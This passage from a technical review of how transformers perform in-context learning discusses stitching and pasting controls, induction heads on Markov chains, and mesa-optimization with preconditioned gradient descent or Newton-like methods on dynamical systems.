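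Lu and colleagues also froze transformers trained on other data. One trained only to recall bit strings scored 97.8% on the digits, nearly as high as the language model. So a second control for pasting is to use upper layers trained on something other than regression. If they did as well as Guo and colleagues' layers, the experiment would show that training produces generally useful layers, but it would not be evidence of a learning stage for regression.

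### When a trained connector misleads

Pasting is closely related to stitching, in which researchers join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. They usually freeze both halves and train a simple layer to connect them. If the combined network performs well, researchers often conclude that the two halves represent similar information. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching this way and argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail to connect.

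Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion is unreliable. They used a connector to join a network trained to recognise grey handwritten digits to the lower layers of a network trained only on patches of plain colour. After the connector was trained on the colour patches, the digit network could sort colours with 100% accuracy. They then removed the lower network. For each class they drew a random vector, made noisy copies of it, and fed these through a connector into a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With the connector attached before the network's third block, the network classified the noise with 97% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network on real photographs.

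Smith and colleagues think that stitching works in these cases because the incoming data form well-separated clusters, which the connector can assign to the upper network's classes. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and the connector learned the shifted assignment.

This particular shortcut doesn't work in pasting. A connector can learn a fixed assignment of clusters to classes during its own training, but the regression problems have a new w in every prompt, which the network has to infer from the examples. A linear input part that handles tokens one at a time cannot do that, and the transformer block failed to do it alone. The critique therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the frozen layers do most of the regression after pasting. It does weaken inferences about what those layers do in the original network,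 because the input part may use them in a way that the original lower layers never did.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) gives evidence that trained connectors tend to do this. It compares two ways of fitting a connector, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) calls task loss matching and direct matching. Task loss matching trains the connector to make the final output correct. Direct matching fits it to reproduce the activations that the upper layers normally receive, regardless of the output.

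Balogh and Jelasity stitched image classifiers to themselves at every pair of layers as a basic check, since each layer should match itself best. With direct matching, it always did. With task loss matching, this held in 64% of cases for one type of network and 24% for a small vision transformer, even though training had started from the directly matched connectors. In most cases, additional networks trained to recognise unusual activations could separate the task-trained connectors' output from normal activations almost perfectly, so the upper layers were producing correct answers from inputs unlike any they had received before.

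These results come from image classifiers, and Balogh and Jelasity say it is unclear how general they are. But Guo and colleagues trained their input part on the task loss too, so the same thing could have happened in their experiment. Balogh and Jelasity add that task loss matching is still a good way to show that two representations do *not* fit together. Similarly, a failure in the pasting experiment would have been strong evidence against a self-contained learning stage, but the upper layers passed.

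### Which controls the pasting study included

In the appendices of the pasting study, Guo and colleagues report further checks besides the one-layer baseline. They started the trainable block from either random weights or the original layer 4, and the choice made no difference to the results, so the pasted network does not depend on anything stored in that layer. They also repeated the experiment with a network trained at a noise level of 0.5 and found much the same pattern.

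Stitching has a control similar to the one-layer baseline. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much unwanted learning the connector does, since little of any success can then come from what the lower half has learned. Both controls concern the part below the frozen layers.

Keeping the original output matrix was another useful restriction, which neither Lu and colleagues nor Bhattamishra and colleagues imposed. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the input embeddings of their random transformers, leaving the output matrix fixed, accuracy on new modular sums fell from 100% to about 1%. But accuracy stayed at 100% on the other three tasks, so a fixed output matrix does not by itself rule out success with random layers.

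Guo and colleagues do not report results for pasting onto frozen random layers, or onto upper layers from a network trained on a different kind of task. They also tried only one cut, after layer 4, and did not test the pasted network on problems outside the range used to train its input part.

The most important omission is a control with random upper layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues' result on nearest neighbours suggests that random layers would do much worse than trained ones, and I would not expect them to achieve near-optimal regression. But without the comparison, we can't tell how much of the near-optimal performance comes from what the upper layers learned in training and how much any stack of eight layers would make possible.

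### Near-optimal error does not identify the algorithm

Even if the control came out as expected, and only trained upper layers allowed near-optimal regression, it would still be uncertain which procedure those layers run. Naim and colleagues raise this problem for whole transformers. They trained more than 30 models on one-dimensional linear functions, then tested them on functions with larger coefficients. The table gives mean squared errors for a 12-layer model trained with a, b and x drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the tests, x kept that distribution, but a and b had the standard deviation in the first column.

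| Standard deviation of a and b | 12-layer transformer | Average of the three nearest labels | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

The labels contain no noise, so least squares would have zero error in every row. The transformer matches it in the first row, but in the last row the transformer's error is 37% of the error from always predicting zero. Averaging the labels of the three nearest examples is a cruder method, but it does slightly worse than the transformer in the first row and far better in the last.

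Naim and colleagues trace the errors to what they call boundary values, limits that the predictions do not exceed. They located these limits most precisely in models trained with a, b and x between −5 and 5, where the largest possible label is 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of f(x) = 9x, the largest of these models followed the line until the output reached about 30, then predicted roughly 30 for larger inputs. Training on a wider range moved the limits outward but made the models less accurate on small values.

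They conclude that the models do not perform linear regression at all, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. If every label in a prompt is ten times as large, the predictions of least squares, ridge regression (with the same penalty) and the gradient step in linear attention also become ten times as large. A network whose predictions stop at 30 cannot be computing any of these exactly, but it may well compute an approximation that works only within the training range. Standard transformers contain softmax, normalisation and MLPs, which are all nonlinear, and training does not optimise their accuracy on labels that never occur in it. Naim and colleagues propose instead that the models interpolate between input-output relations stored during training, but they say that they have not shown this.

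Near-optimal error rules out more alternatives in the pasting experiment, which uses 20 dimensions, than it does in one dimension. Forty points are very sparse in 20 dimensions, so averaging the labels of nearby points could not come close to ridge regression. Garg and colleagues used this averaging method as a baseline, along with a simple estimate of w that averages the products y_i·x_i. Both would be useful comparisons for the pasted networks with linear input parts, because a method of this kind might explain their middling errors.

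Low error cannot distinguish between methods that reach the optimum. Enough steps of gradient descent, a faster iterative method and a direct solution of the ridge equations all give practically the same predictions. Any of them would count as a learning stage, but testing the strongest claim about a split between lower and upper layers requires knowing which one the upper layers use.

### A stronger pasting test

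A stronger version of the experiment would attach the same three input parts to several sets of frozen layers and compare the error between sets. The sets would be the original layers 5 to 12, random layers of the same shape, and layers from networks trained on other tasks.

It would also repeat the experiment with the cut after each layer in turn. If the network has a distinct learning stage, the error should stay low while the cut moves up through the preparation layers, then rise once the cut removes layers that do the learning. A gradual rise from the bottom would suggest that learning is spread across the network. Each cut would need its own random control, because a lower cut leaves more frozen layers for the input part to use.

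After training, the experimenter should freeze the input part too and test the complete pasted network on new kinds of problems. One simple test is to multiply all labels by ten, which would multiply a fixed ridge regression's predictions by exactly ten. Failure on large labels would show the range over which the learning stage behaves like regression, but not that the stage is absent.

The most informative addition would be to train the input part to take Φ(x_i) and y_i and reproduce the activations that the original layer 4 produces for the same example, instead of training it to predict labels. Training would then no longer favor unusual activations that happen to give good predictions. If the upper layers still solved new regression problems, this would be much better evidence that they perform regression on data in the format they normally receive.

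A failure would be harder to interpret, because layer 4 may pass on information that the input part cannot recover from Φ(x_i) and y_i, such as parts of the raw input. The match would then be imperfect even if the upper layers ignore that information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) raises this objection to direct matching in general, and proposes training the connector so that the activations in the later layers match those of the original network. Applied to pasting, this would penalise only differences that affect what the upper layers compute.

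## Induction heads and Markov chains: copy first, then look up

The pasting experiment did not show which procedure the upper layers run. Researchers know far more about a simpler circuit, the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two attention heads in different layers. If A was followed by B earlier in the prompt and A appears again, the two heads together raise the probability of B.

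### The circuit, token by token

Take the prompt A B C D A, which should continue with B. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | B | C | D |

In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the A at position 5, with the stored predecessors. The only match is at position 2, so the head attends there. It copies the token at that position, B, into the residual stream at position 5, which makes B the more likely output.

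The first step, token binding, treats each token as a label and its predecessor as the input, so every pair of neighbouring tokens is a context example. The second step is a very simple learning procedure, which finds an example with the same input as the query and returns its label. It works for any tokens A and B, even if they never occurred together in training.

The second step cannot work without the first, for the same reason as in regression, because a single attention layer scores each context token separately. The prompt A B C D A should continue with B, and C B A D A should continue with D. Both prompts have B at position 2 and D at position 4, so the ratio of their attention weights is the same in both, and the layer cannot switch its prediction from B to D. After the copying step, position 2 also stores its predecessor, which is A in the first prompt and C in the second. Position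 4 stores C in the first and A in the second, so the induction head can look for the stored A and attend to B in the first prompt and D in the second.

Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different version in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions into the current token's representation. The later head then attends to the position after each one. The earlier head prepares the query instead of the context examples, but the later head still depends on its output.

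### The evidence in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This measure covers any use of the context, not only learning from labelled examples. In models with at least two layers, this drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed induction heads and never showed much in-context learning.

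Something else could have caused both changes, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make each token's key a trainable mixture of its own key and the previous token's key. This mixture supplies the information that a previous-token head normally would. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. As in pasting, the learning step worked when its input came from another source. The result shows what one layer can learn to do when it has the altered keys from the start of training, but it doesn't establish what the upper layers of an ordinary network do.

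The best evidence is that almost all in-context learning disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models. In small models with MLPs, they say the results of this test only suggest that the heads play a main role. They didn't run the test on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. In the largest model, they found heads that copy repeated text and also make looser matches, such as between a word and its translation. But they caution that other circuits spanning several layers may form in the same period and matter more in large models.

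Later ablations tested whether the lookup in language models depends on the copying step. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the effect of removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models, on a synthetic test of induction:

| Model | Accuracy before | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
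| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The effect is in the expected direction, but the models did poorly on the test to begin with, and in OLMoE removing random heads caused most of the same drop in performance.

Other ablations narrow the claim that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Function-vector heads overlap little with induction heads, sit slightly deeper in the network, and contribute more to learning from a few labelled examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms this in three further models, but finds that removing induction heads does more damage on the measure based on token loss, which is the one Olsson and colleagues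 used.

### From copying to counting

Copying a single token is a poor way to predict a sequence in which A is sometimes followed by B and sometimes by something else. The simplest such sequences come from Markov chains, in which the current state determines only the probabilities of the next one. A transition matrix lists these probabilities for every pair of states.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states. Every sequence had a new random transition matrix, which the network had to estimate from the sequence itself. Suppose the sequence so far is

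A B A A B A B B A

The last state is A. Earlier, A was followed by B three times and by A once, so the observed frequency of B after A is 3/4. If all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one to each count, giving (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Ignoring the order would give five As and four Bs, which wrongly favours A.

The circuit for this task is almost the same as before. The first layer stores each state's predecessor. The second layer spreads its attention evenly over all tokens whose stored predecessor is A. Here those tokens are B, A, B and B, so averaging them gives B a weight of 3/4. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. In their trained networks, both layers had the expected attention patterns, and the predictions were close to the best possible. A one-layer network did not reach this solution.

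The second layer now fits the definition of a learning stage better, because it combines several examples into an estimate. However, it estimates only the row of the transition matrix for the current state.

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show that the same circuit can use partial matches as well as exact ones. They studied chains in which the next state depends on the last k states, where exact repetitions are often too rare for reliable counts. In their construction, k heads in the first layer copy the last k states into each token. The second layer then gives each earlier position a weight of e^(βm), where m is the number of states on which its history agrees with the current one. With k = 2 and β = 2, a full match gets a weight of about 55, a match on one state about 7, and a mismatch 1. The partial matches matter most when there are few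 full ones.

A token that marks the start of the sequence can supply the added counts. If it gets as much attention as two matches and contributes equally to A and B, the estimate in the example changes from 3/4 to 2/3. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers, which matched or beat the classical counting methods they were compared with. All these methods need states that recur. When the states are vectors that never repeat exactly, as in the dynamical systems of the next section, a network can use least squares instead.

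Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, added a second step to the preparation. In their Markov chains, the next state depends on only some of the recent states, such as those one and three steps back. These positions are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities differ between sequences. The first attention layer copies the recent states into each token, and an MLP then keeps the informative ones. The second attention layer compares the results and averages the states that followed a match. The choice of positions corresponds to Φ in the regression experiments, and the transition probabilities to w.

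Chen and colleagues proved that such a network exists and that training converges to it. But the proof's setup largely determines in advance what each layer will do. The first attention layer can use only positions, each of its heads starts out weighted slightly toward a different position, and the three components are trained one after another. Chen and colleagues report similar results from training all three at once.

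A network need not learn the stages in the order it runs them. In a simplified version of their network, Edelman and colleagues found that the second layer moves towards the right solution first. The first layer initially gets no useful signal about which position to copy, and begins to favour the previous position only after the second layer has changed. The researchers saw less clear signs of the same order in the full transformer.

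### Training on a limited number of chains

In these experiments every sequence came from a new chain, so memorising chains could not help. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy instead drew K ten-state transition matrices before training and generated all training sequences from them. The network had two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. It could learn to estimate transition probabilities from the sequence, which also works for new chains. Alternatively, it could store the K matrices in its weights and use the sequence only to identify the right one, which takes fewer observations.

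Either approach can use one-point statistics, meaning how often each state occurs, or two-point statistics, meaning how often one state follows another. This gives four strategies. Gibson and colleagues calculated the ideal predictions for each and compared them with the network's predictions throughout training. The network was nearly always close to one of the four:

| Strategy | What the first attention layer does | What happens next |
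|---|---|---|
| One-point generalising | Averages all states | The first MLP turns the frequencies into a prediction |
| One-point memorising | Averages all states | Both MLPs use the frequencies and the current state to retrieve stored probabilities |
| Two-point generalising | Copies the previous state | The second attention layer averages the states that followed earlier copies of the current one |
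| Two-point memorising | Copies the previous state | The second attention layer averages over all pairs, and the second MLP retrieves stored probabilities |

To find these circuits, Gibson and colleagues ablated each connection between components in turn. They then ablated all the seemingly unimportant connections together to check that the remaining circuit still worked.

The one-point strategies have no separate preparation stage, because the first attention layer already combines the examples by averaging the raw states. Both two-point strategies need token binding as their first step, and neither appeared in a one-layer version of the network.

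Two-point generalising uses a statistical induction head, with a clear preparation stage followed by a learning stage. It differs slightly from the textbook circuit in that the second attention layer takes its queries, keys and values mainly from the first MLP, which reworks the pairs after the first attention layer forms them.

Two-point memorising also prepares pairs, but uses them differently. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector, and it identifies the chain. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state to retrieve the next-state probabilities.

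The first MLP is essential to the preparation here. The repeating sequences AABBAABB… and ABABABAB… contain the same proportions of A and B but have different transitions. If the vector for a pair were the sum of a vector for the earlier state and a vector for the later state, both sequences would have the same long-run average, so the first MLP has to give each pair a vector that is not just such a sum.

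Gibson and colleagues tested the last step by activation patching. They recorded the task vector on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the second. This shows that the second MLP uses whatever task vector it receives. The result is strong because they could say in advance what the new prediction should be.

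A similar test of the statistical induction head would replace a single stored predecessor. In the worked example, changing the stored predecessor at position 7 from A to B would leave three matching positions, which hold B, A and B. The head's estimate of how often B follows A should then fall from 3/4 to 2/3.

Whether the memorising circuit has a learning stage depends on how broadly we define learning. The upper layer does combine the prepared pairs and apply the result to the current state. But linear probes suggest that the task vector represents which stored chain is likely, not the transition frequencies, and the network predicts poorly on chains outside its training set. The memorising circuit selects a rule it already has, whereas the induction head can estimate a new one.

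Averaging alone does not cause this limitation. Gibson and colleagues also trained a reduced model that only embeds pairs, averages them and decodes the result. It made nearly ideal predictions on new chains when it had many training chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough for every entry of a ten-by-ten matrix. The full transformer could also generalise this way when they forced its second attention layer to average evenly and made its residual stream wide enough. An induction head is therefore not the only possible learning stage for this task.

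### Two boundaries in the training data

All the networks began with one-point generalising. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains moved to one-point memorising and then gradually to two-point memorising, while those trained on more switched abruptly to two-point generalising.

Near this first boundary, networks that differed only in their random starting weights could end up on either side. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between two circuits that develop at the same time. Whichever starts to predict well first reduces the remaining error, which weakens the training signal for the other. Memorising more chains takes longer, but the number of chains hardly affects how fast an induction head forms.

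They tested the explanation by changing how fast each circuit learned. Cutting the training signal for previous-state attention to a tenth slowed the induction head and roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence sped up memorising and raised the boundary about tenfold. Neither change affected what the network could represent in its ordinary layers, so the outcome near the boundary depends on how training proceeds as well as on which solution is best.

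Above the first boundary, generalising may be only temporary. If the network can store the chains, memorising them gives a lower training loss, so with enough further training the memorising circuit replaces the induction head. The delay grows with the number of chains, K, roughly in proportion to 1/(7000 − K)². Extrapolating this trend suggests that the replacement never happens above about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, puts the limit at about 5,000.

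The second boundary seems to come from a limit on retrieval rather than preparation. In the reduced model, making the first MLP deeper hardly changed how many chains the network could usefully memorise, but removing a hidden layer from the second MLP cut that number about tenfold.

The training data therefore affect what kind of learning the upper layer does more than they affect whether the lower layer prepares anything. By the end of training, networks on both sides of the first boundary copy the previous state in the first attention layer. Between the two boundaries, a network can acquire a general learning stage and then lose it, while the copying remains. The preparation does change somewhat, because the first MLP has to produce pair vectors that survive averaging. The stages may also become less distinct. In the memorising networks with 64 and 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues had to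 restore many more connections before the isolated circuit worked well, although exchanging task vectors still had the expected effect.

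## Predicting the next state of a dynamical system: building a training set inside the model

States that are vectors of real numbers practically never repeat, so a network cannot look up what followed the current state, as it can in the Markov chains above, and has to infer a rule instead. To study this case, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers on dynamical systems, in which each state determines the next one up to some noise. (The results below are from their 2024 revision.) In the simplest version,

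s_{t+1} = W·s_t + noise

where W is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Each sequence has a new W and a new starting state. The network receives one state per token, and training reduces the squared error of its prediction for the next state at every position.

Unlike a regression prompt, such a sequence contains no labelled pairs. The network can still learn W if it pairs each state, as an input, with the next state, as its label. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that trained transformers do this in their first layers and then fit W to the pairs with an optimisation method. They call such a method a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimisation procedure that a model acquires through training.

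### From a sequence to a least-squares problem

Suppose each state is a single number and W doubles it. (Doubling is not orthogonal, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) After 1, 2, 4, the network should predict 8. The sequence contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are also the context examples from the opening section. The last state, 4, is the query. The 2 appears in both pairs, first as a label and then as an input.

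After token binding, the token at position i holds both halves of a pair, s_{i−1} and s_i. The pairs then define a least-squares objective for any candidate matrix V:

L(V) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − V·s_i‖²

The sum runs over all pairs so far. For 1, 2, 4 it equals ½[(2 − V)² + (4 − 2V)²], which is zero at V = 2.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on this objective at every position in parallel, much as in their earlier construction for regression. Single linear attention layers trained on tokens that already held both states learned almost exactly this step. These results left open whether an ordinary transformer, given one state per token, would form the pairs itself.

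### What the lower layers copy and compute

They trained seven-layer transformers with softmax attention and MLPs, then fitted linear probes to the first layer's output at position 50. The probes recovered state 49 almost perfectly, but their error rose quickly for earlier states. The attention weights are consistent with this result. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer's heads attended almost only to the current and previous tokens, whatever the states were.

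The network copied more states when one was not enough to predict the next. For example, suppose a point moves around a circle in steps of 60 degrees and the network receives only its horizontal position, which runs 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1. After 0.5, the next value can be −0.5 or 1, depending on which way the point is moving. Two consecutive values determine the next, because each value equals the previous one minus the one before that. This rule is still linear, but it acts on a pair of observations.

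In the partly observed version of the task, the hidden state had 15 numbers and the network received only five combinations of them at each step. Without noise, a linear rule needs at least three consecutive observations to predict the next one. The probes recovered observations 46 to 49 from the first layer's output at position 50. The number of copied observations therefore changes with the task roughly as the least-squares account predicts. The copies were also clearer in networks with more room in the residual stream.

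In a third version, a fixed MLP transforms each state before W acts on it, so the MLP serves as the representation function Φ. Linear probes recovered the transformed state from the early layers, with the largest improvements at the early MLPs, and a binding step followed. Guo and colleagues found the same order in regression.

Guo and colleagues tested a harder system, in which Φ takes several consecutive states at once:

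x_{i+1} = Wᵀ·Φ(x_{i−2}, x_{i−1}, x_i) + noise

This task requires two rounds of copying. The network must first copy x_{i−2} and x_{i−1} into the token of x_i to compute Φ there. Once every token has its own representation, the network must copy the preceding token's representation into the current token. That copied representation is the input whose label is x_i, and the current token's own representation is the query. Guo and colleagues proved that a transformer can work this way, with the first round of copying in its first layer.

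They then probed a trained 12-layer network whose predictions were close to Bayes-optimal. The probes looked for each earlier input multiplied by the first weight matrix of Φ, because a layer can copy and multiply in one step. Information from x_{i−1} appeared in the current token at layer 3, and information from x_{i−2} at layer 4. Φ became easier to read between layers 4 and 6. In the second round, the network copied only the immediately preceding representation. The probes found no sign of older ones, which would have been useless as inputs for the label x_i.

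That selectivity is good evidence for a preparation stage with a specific purpose, because a network that just gathered recent information would also have copied older representations. However, the first round of copying came at layers 3 and 4 instead of layer 1, where the construction puts it, and the probes don't show what the first two layers contribute.

### Why the upper layers are unlikely to look up neighbours

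Token binding is also the first half of an induction head. The second half, in a version for vectors, would compare the current state with all earlier ones and average their successors:

prediction = Σ s_{i+1}·softmax(β·s_i·s_t)

With a large β, nearly all the weight goes to the most similar earlier state. This lookup depends on softmax being strongly nonlinear, whereas a gradient step uses the raw products as weights and needs only linear attention.

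Von Oswald and colleagues used this difference to test which kind of computation the upper layers perform. For each attention layer in a trained transformer, they trained a linear attention layer to reproduce its outputs, swapped it in, and measured the whole network's loss. They repeated this for states with 4 to 60 dimensions, using sequences four times as long as the number of dimensions. With enough dimensions, replacing any single layer above the first raised the loss very little, but a linear copy of the first layer remained a poor substitute. Attention needs softmax to single out one token, so this result fits a first layer that copies and later layers that learn.

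The test replaced one layer at a time, so it does not show that the network would still work if all the upper layers were linear. The approximation was also worse in low dimensions, where lookup is a more plausible alternative.

Lookup predicts the next state from what followed similar earlier states, and similar states become rare as the dimension grows. If 240 earlier states pointed in random directions in 60 dimensions, the closest one would typically be about 70 degrees away from the current state, and its successor would be a poor guide to the next state. Least squares doesn't need a close match, because every pair of successive states helps to determine W. In theory, if the number of examples per dimension stays the same, the error of well-regularised linear regression does not depend on the dimension, while the error of lookup methods generally grows exponentially with it. In simulations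 on the dynamical systems, the loss of least squares hardly changed with the dimension, while the loss of lookup increased, even with the best β for each dimension.

### Predicting and conditioning in the same layers

In the opening section, a gradient step with a fixed step size overshot on the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), predicting 12 instead of 6 for the query 3. A network can avoid this by rescaling the query first. The squares of the two inputs add up to 10, and dividing the query by 10 gives 0.3. The attention sum, without any further step size, is then

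2·(1 × 0.3) + 6·(3 × 0.3) = 0.6 + 5.4 = 6

which is the least-squares prediction. For vectors, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of Σ s_i·s_iᵀ, plus a small term for regularisation. This is called preconditioning.

Attention has no built-in division, but several layers can approximate it. To divide 3 by 10, for example, they can start with z = 0 and repeatedly replace z with z + 0.05·(3 − 10z). This gives 0.15, 0.225, 0.2625 and so on, halving the distance to 0.3 each time. The product 10z equals Σ x_i·(x_i·z), which is an attention sum, so each repetition takes one linear attention layer. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a series of such layers rescales the query and a final layer takes one gradient step. Stacking ordinary gradient steps works less well when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, because each example's remaining error then comes from a different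 estimate of W, based on fewer pairs.

Preconditioning matters most when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number measures this as the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest. If the ratio is 100, a step size that suits the steepest direction removes only about 1% of the error in the flattest direction per step, so 37% of that error remains after 100 steps.

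Probes suggest that the trained networks rescale the query and improve the prediction at the same time, whereas a network that strictly followed the construction would finish rescaling the query before making a prediction. One set of probes was trained to recover the next state from each layer, and another to recover the rescaled, or preconditioned, query. Both were more accurate at higher layers and with longer sequences.

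These probes could succeed simply because the preconditioned query is closely related to the states. As a control, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention networks on sequences that all had the same W, so the networks didn't need to learn it from the prompt. In these networks, the probes for the preconditioned query did worse and barely improved with depth. The networks also beat the optimisation methods, which start every sequence with no information about W.

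The evidence from accuracy is weaker, though the comparison was fair because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the construction's settings for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell with sequence length almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the construction. The method also described the transformers well on the partly observed task when applied to several joined observations, and on the nonlinear task when applied to the MLP's output.

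They also built their account into a new architecture. Their mesa-layer replaces the attention sum with the exact solution of the regularised least-squares problem,

output = (Σ v_i·k_iᵀ)·(Σ k_i·k_iᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹·q

where k_i, v_i and q are the usual keys, values and query, λ controls the regularisation and I is the identity matrix. Without the inverse in the middle, this is linear attention. The layer updates the inverse with every new token instead of computing it afresh, at the price that training cannot process all positions in parallel.

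A model with one softmax attention layer followed by one mesa-layer did best on all three tasks, ahead of the seven-layer transformers. Models with two mesa-layers generally did worse, and their first layer bound neighbouring states less clearly. So one layer for binding and one for least squares are enough for these tasks, and softmax seems important for the binding. But the softmax and mesa-layer model was trained separately, so its success is only indirect evidence about how the ordinary transformers work.

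### False pairs in an ordinary regression prompt

In the most revealing test, von Oswald and colleagues took transformers that had learned to predict dynamical systems and, without further training, gave them ordinary regression prompts of the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, where y_i = W·x_i. The error fell as the number of examples grew, but it stayed higher than it should have.

The cause is that the first layer binds every token to the one before it. In a dynamical system, all neighbouring states form valid pairs. In a regression prompt, only every other pair is valid. If the rule is doubling, the prompt 1, 2, 3, 6 contains the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), but binding also produces (2, 3), which pairs the first label with an unrelated input. Least squares on all three pairs gives

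(1·2 + 2·3 + 3·6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 26/14 ≈ 1.86

instead of 2. In general, n examples produce n − 1 false pairs.

More examples don't solve the problem. In the experiment, each input is independent of the previous label, so the false pairs add nothing on average to the numerator of the least-squares estimate. But they double the denominator, because W is orthogonal and labels are therefore as long as inputs. With many examples, the estimate from the mixed data approaches half of W, and its squared error approaches a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

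With few examples, the false pairs can do more harm than the true ones do good. The transformers' error rose briefly before it began to fall. Researchers have also observed this initial rise, called early ascent, in language models. Least squares on the same mixture of true and false pairs produced a similar curve, including the rise, so binding is one possible cause of early ascent. This experiment did not test whether it is the cause in language models.

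Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single token to separate the examples, so that no label stood directly before an unrelated input. This lowered the error considerably, although the transformer's weights stayed the same. Adding a trained prefix of 20 tokens lowered it further for the first few examples.

The failure is better evidence for a separate learning stage than another success would be, because many methods predict well on the data they were trained for, but few mistakenly treat y_i and x_{i+1} as an example. The upper layers seem to fit whatever pairs the first layer supplies, as they must if the strongest claim about a split is true. Without a patching test like the one described in the opening section, however, the only evidence is a close match between two error curves.

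### Gradient descent, preconditioning or Newton's method?

Researchers disagree about which optimisation method the upper layers run. Most of the evidence comes from plain linear regression, which is the same learning problem once the pairs exist.

One position is that the layers perform preconditioned gradient descent. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that a single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss takes one such step. The preconditioner is part of the trained weights and reflects both the distribution of inputs and the random variation from having few examples. For deeper networks, they proved only that certain critical points of the training loss, where its slope is zero, correspond to one preconditioned step per layer, and training need not end at one of these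 points.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the Fu and colleagues who studied learning plateaus) argue for a faster method. They compared transformers with an iterative form of Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse. To divide by 10, it starts with an estimate m of 1/10 and repeatedly replaces it with 2m − 10m². Starting from 0.05, the next values are 0.075, 0.094 and 0.0996. Each repetition squares the relative error, whereas the simpler iteration above only halves it, so the error falls from 50% to 25%, 6% and 0.4%.

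Their network had 12 layers and learned from up to 40 noise-free examples in 20 dimensions. They trained a new output matrix for each layer to get a prediction from it, then found how many iterations of each method produced errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

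The comparison on badly conditioned data is more decisive. With a condition number of 100, the transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. This rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer. The steep directions also changed at random from prompt to prompt, so no preconditioner fixed in the weights could have suited all of them, and the network must have used the prompt itself to correct for the curvature.

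Fu and colleagues found a similar match with BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, so the match with Newton's method does not establish that transformers use it. They claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope. They also proved that a transformer can run Newton's method at one iteration per layer, plus eight extra layers. The trained layers advanced by about three iterations each, so they cannot be following that construction exactly.

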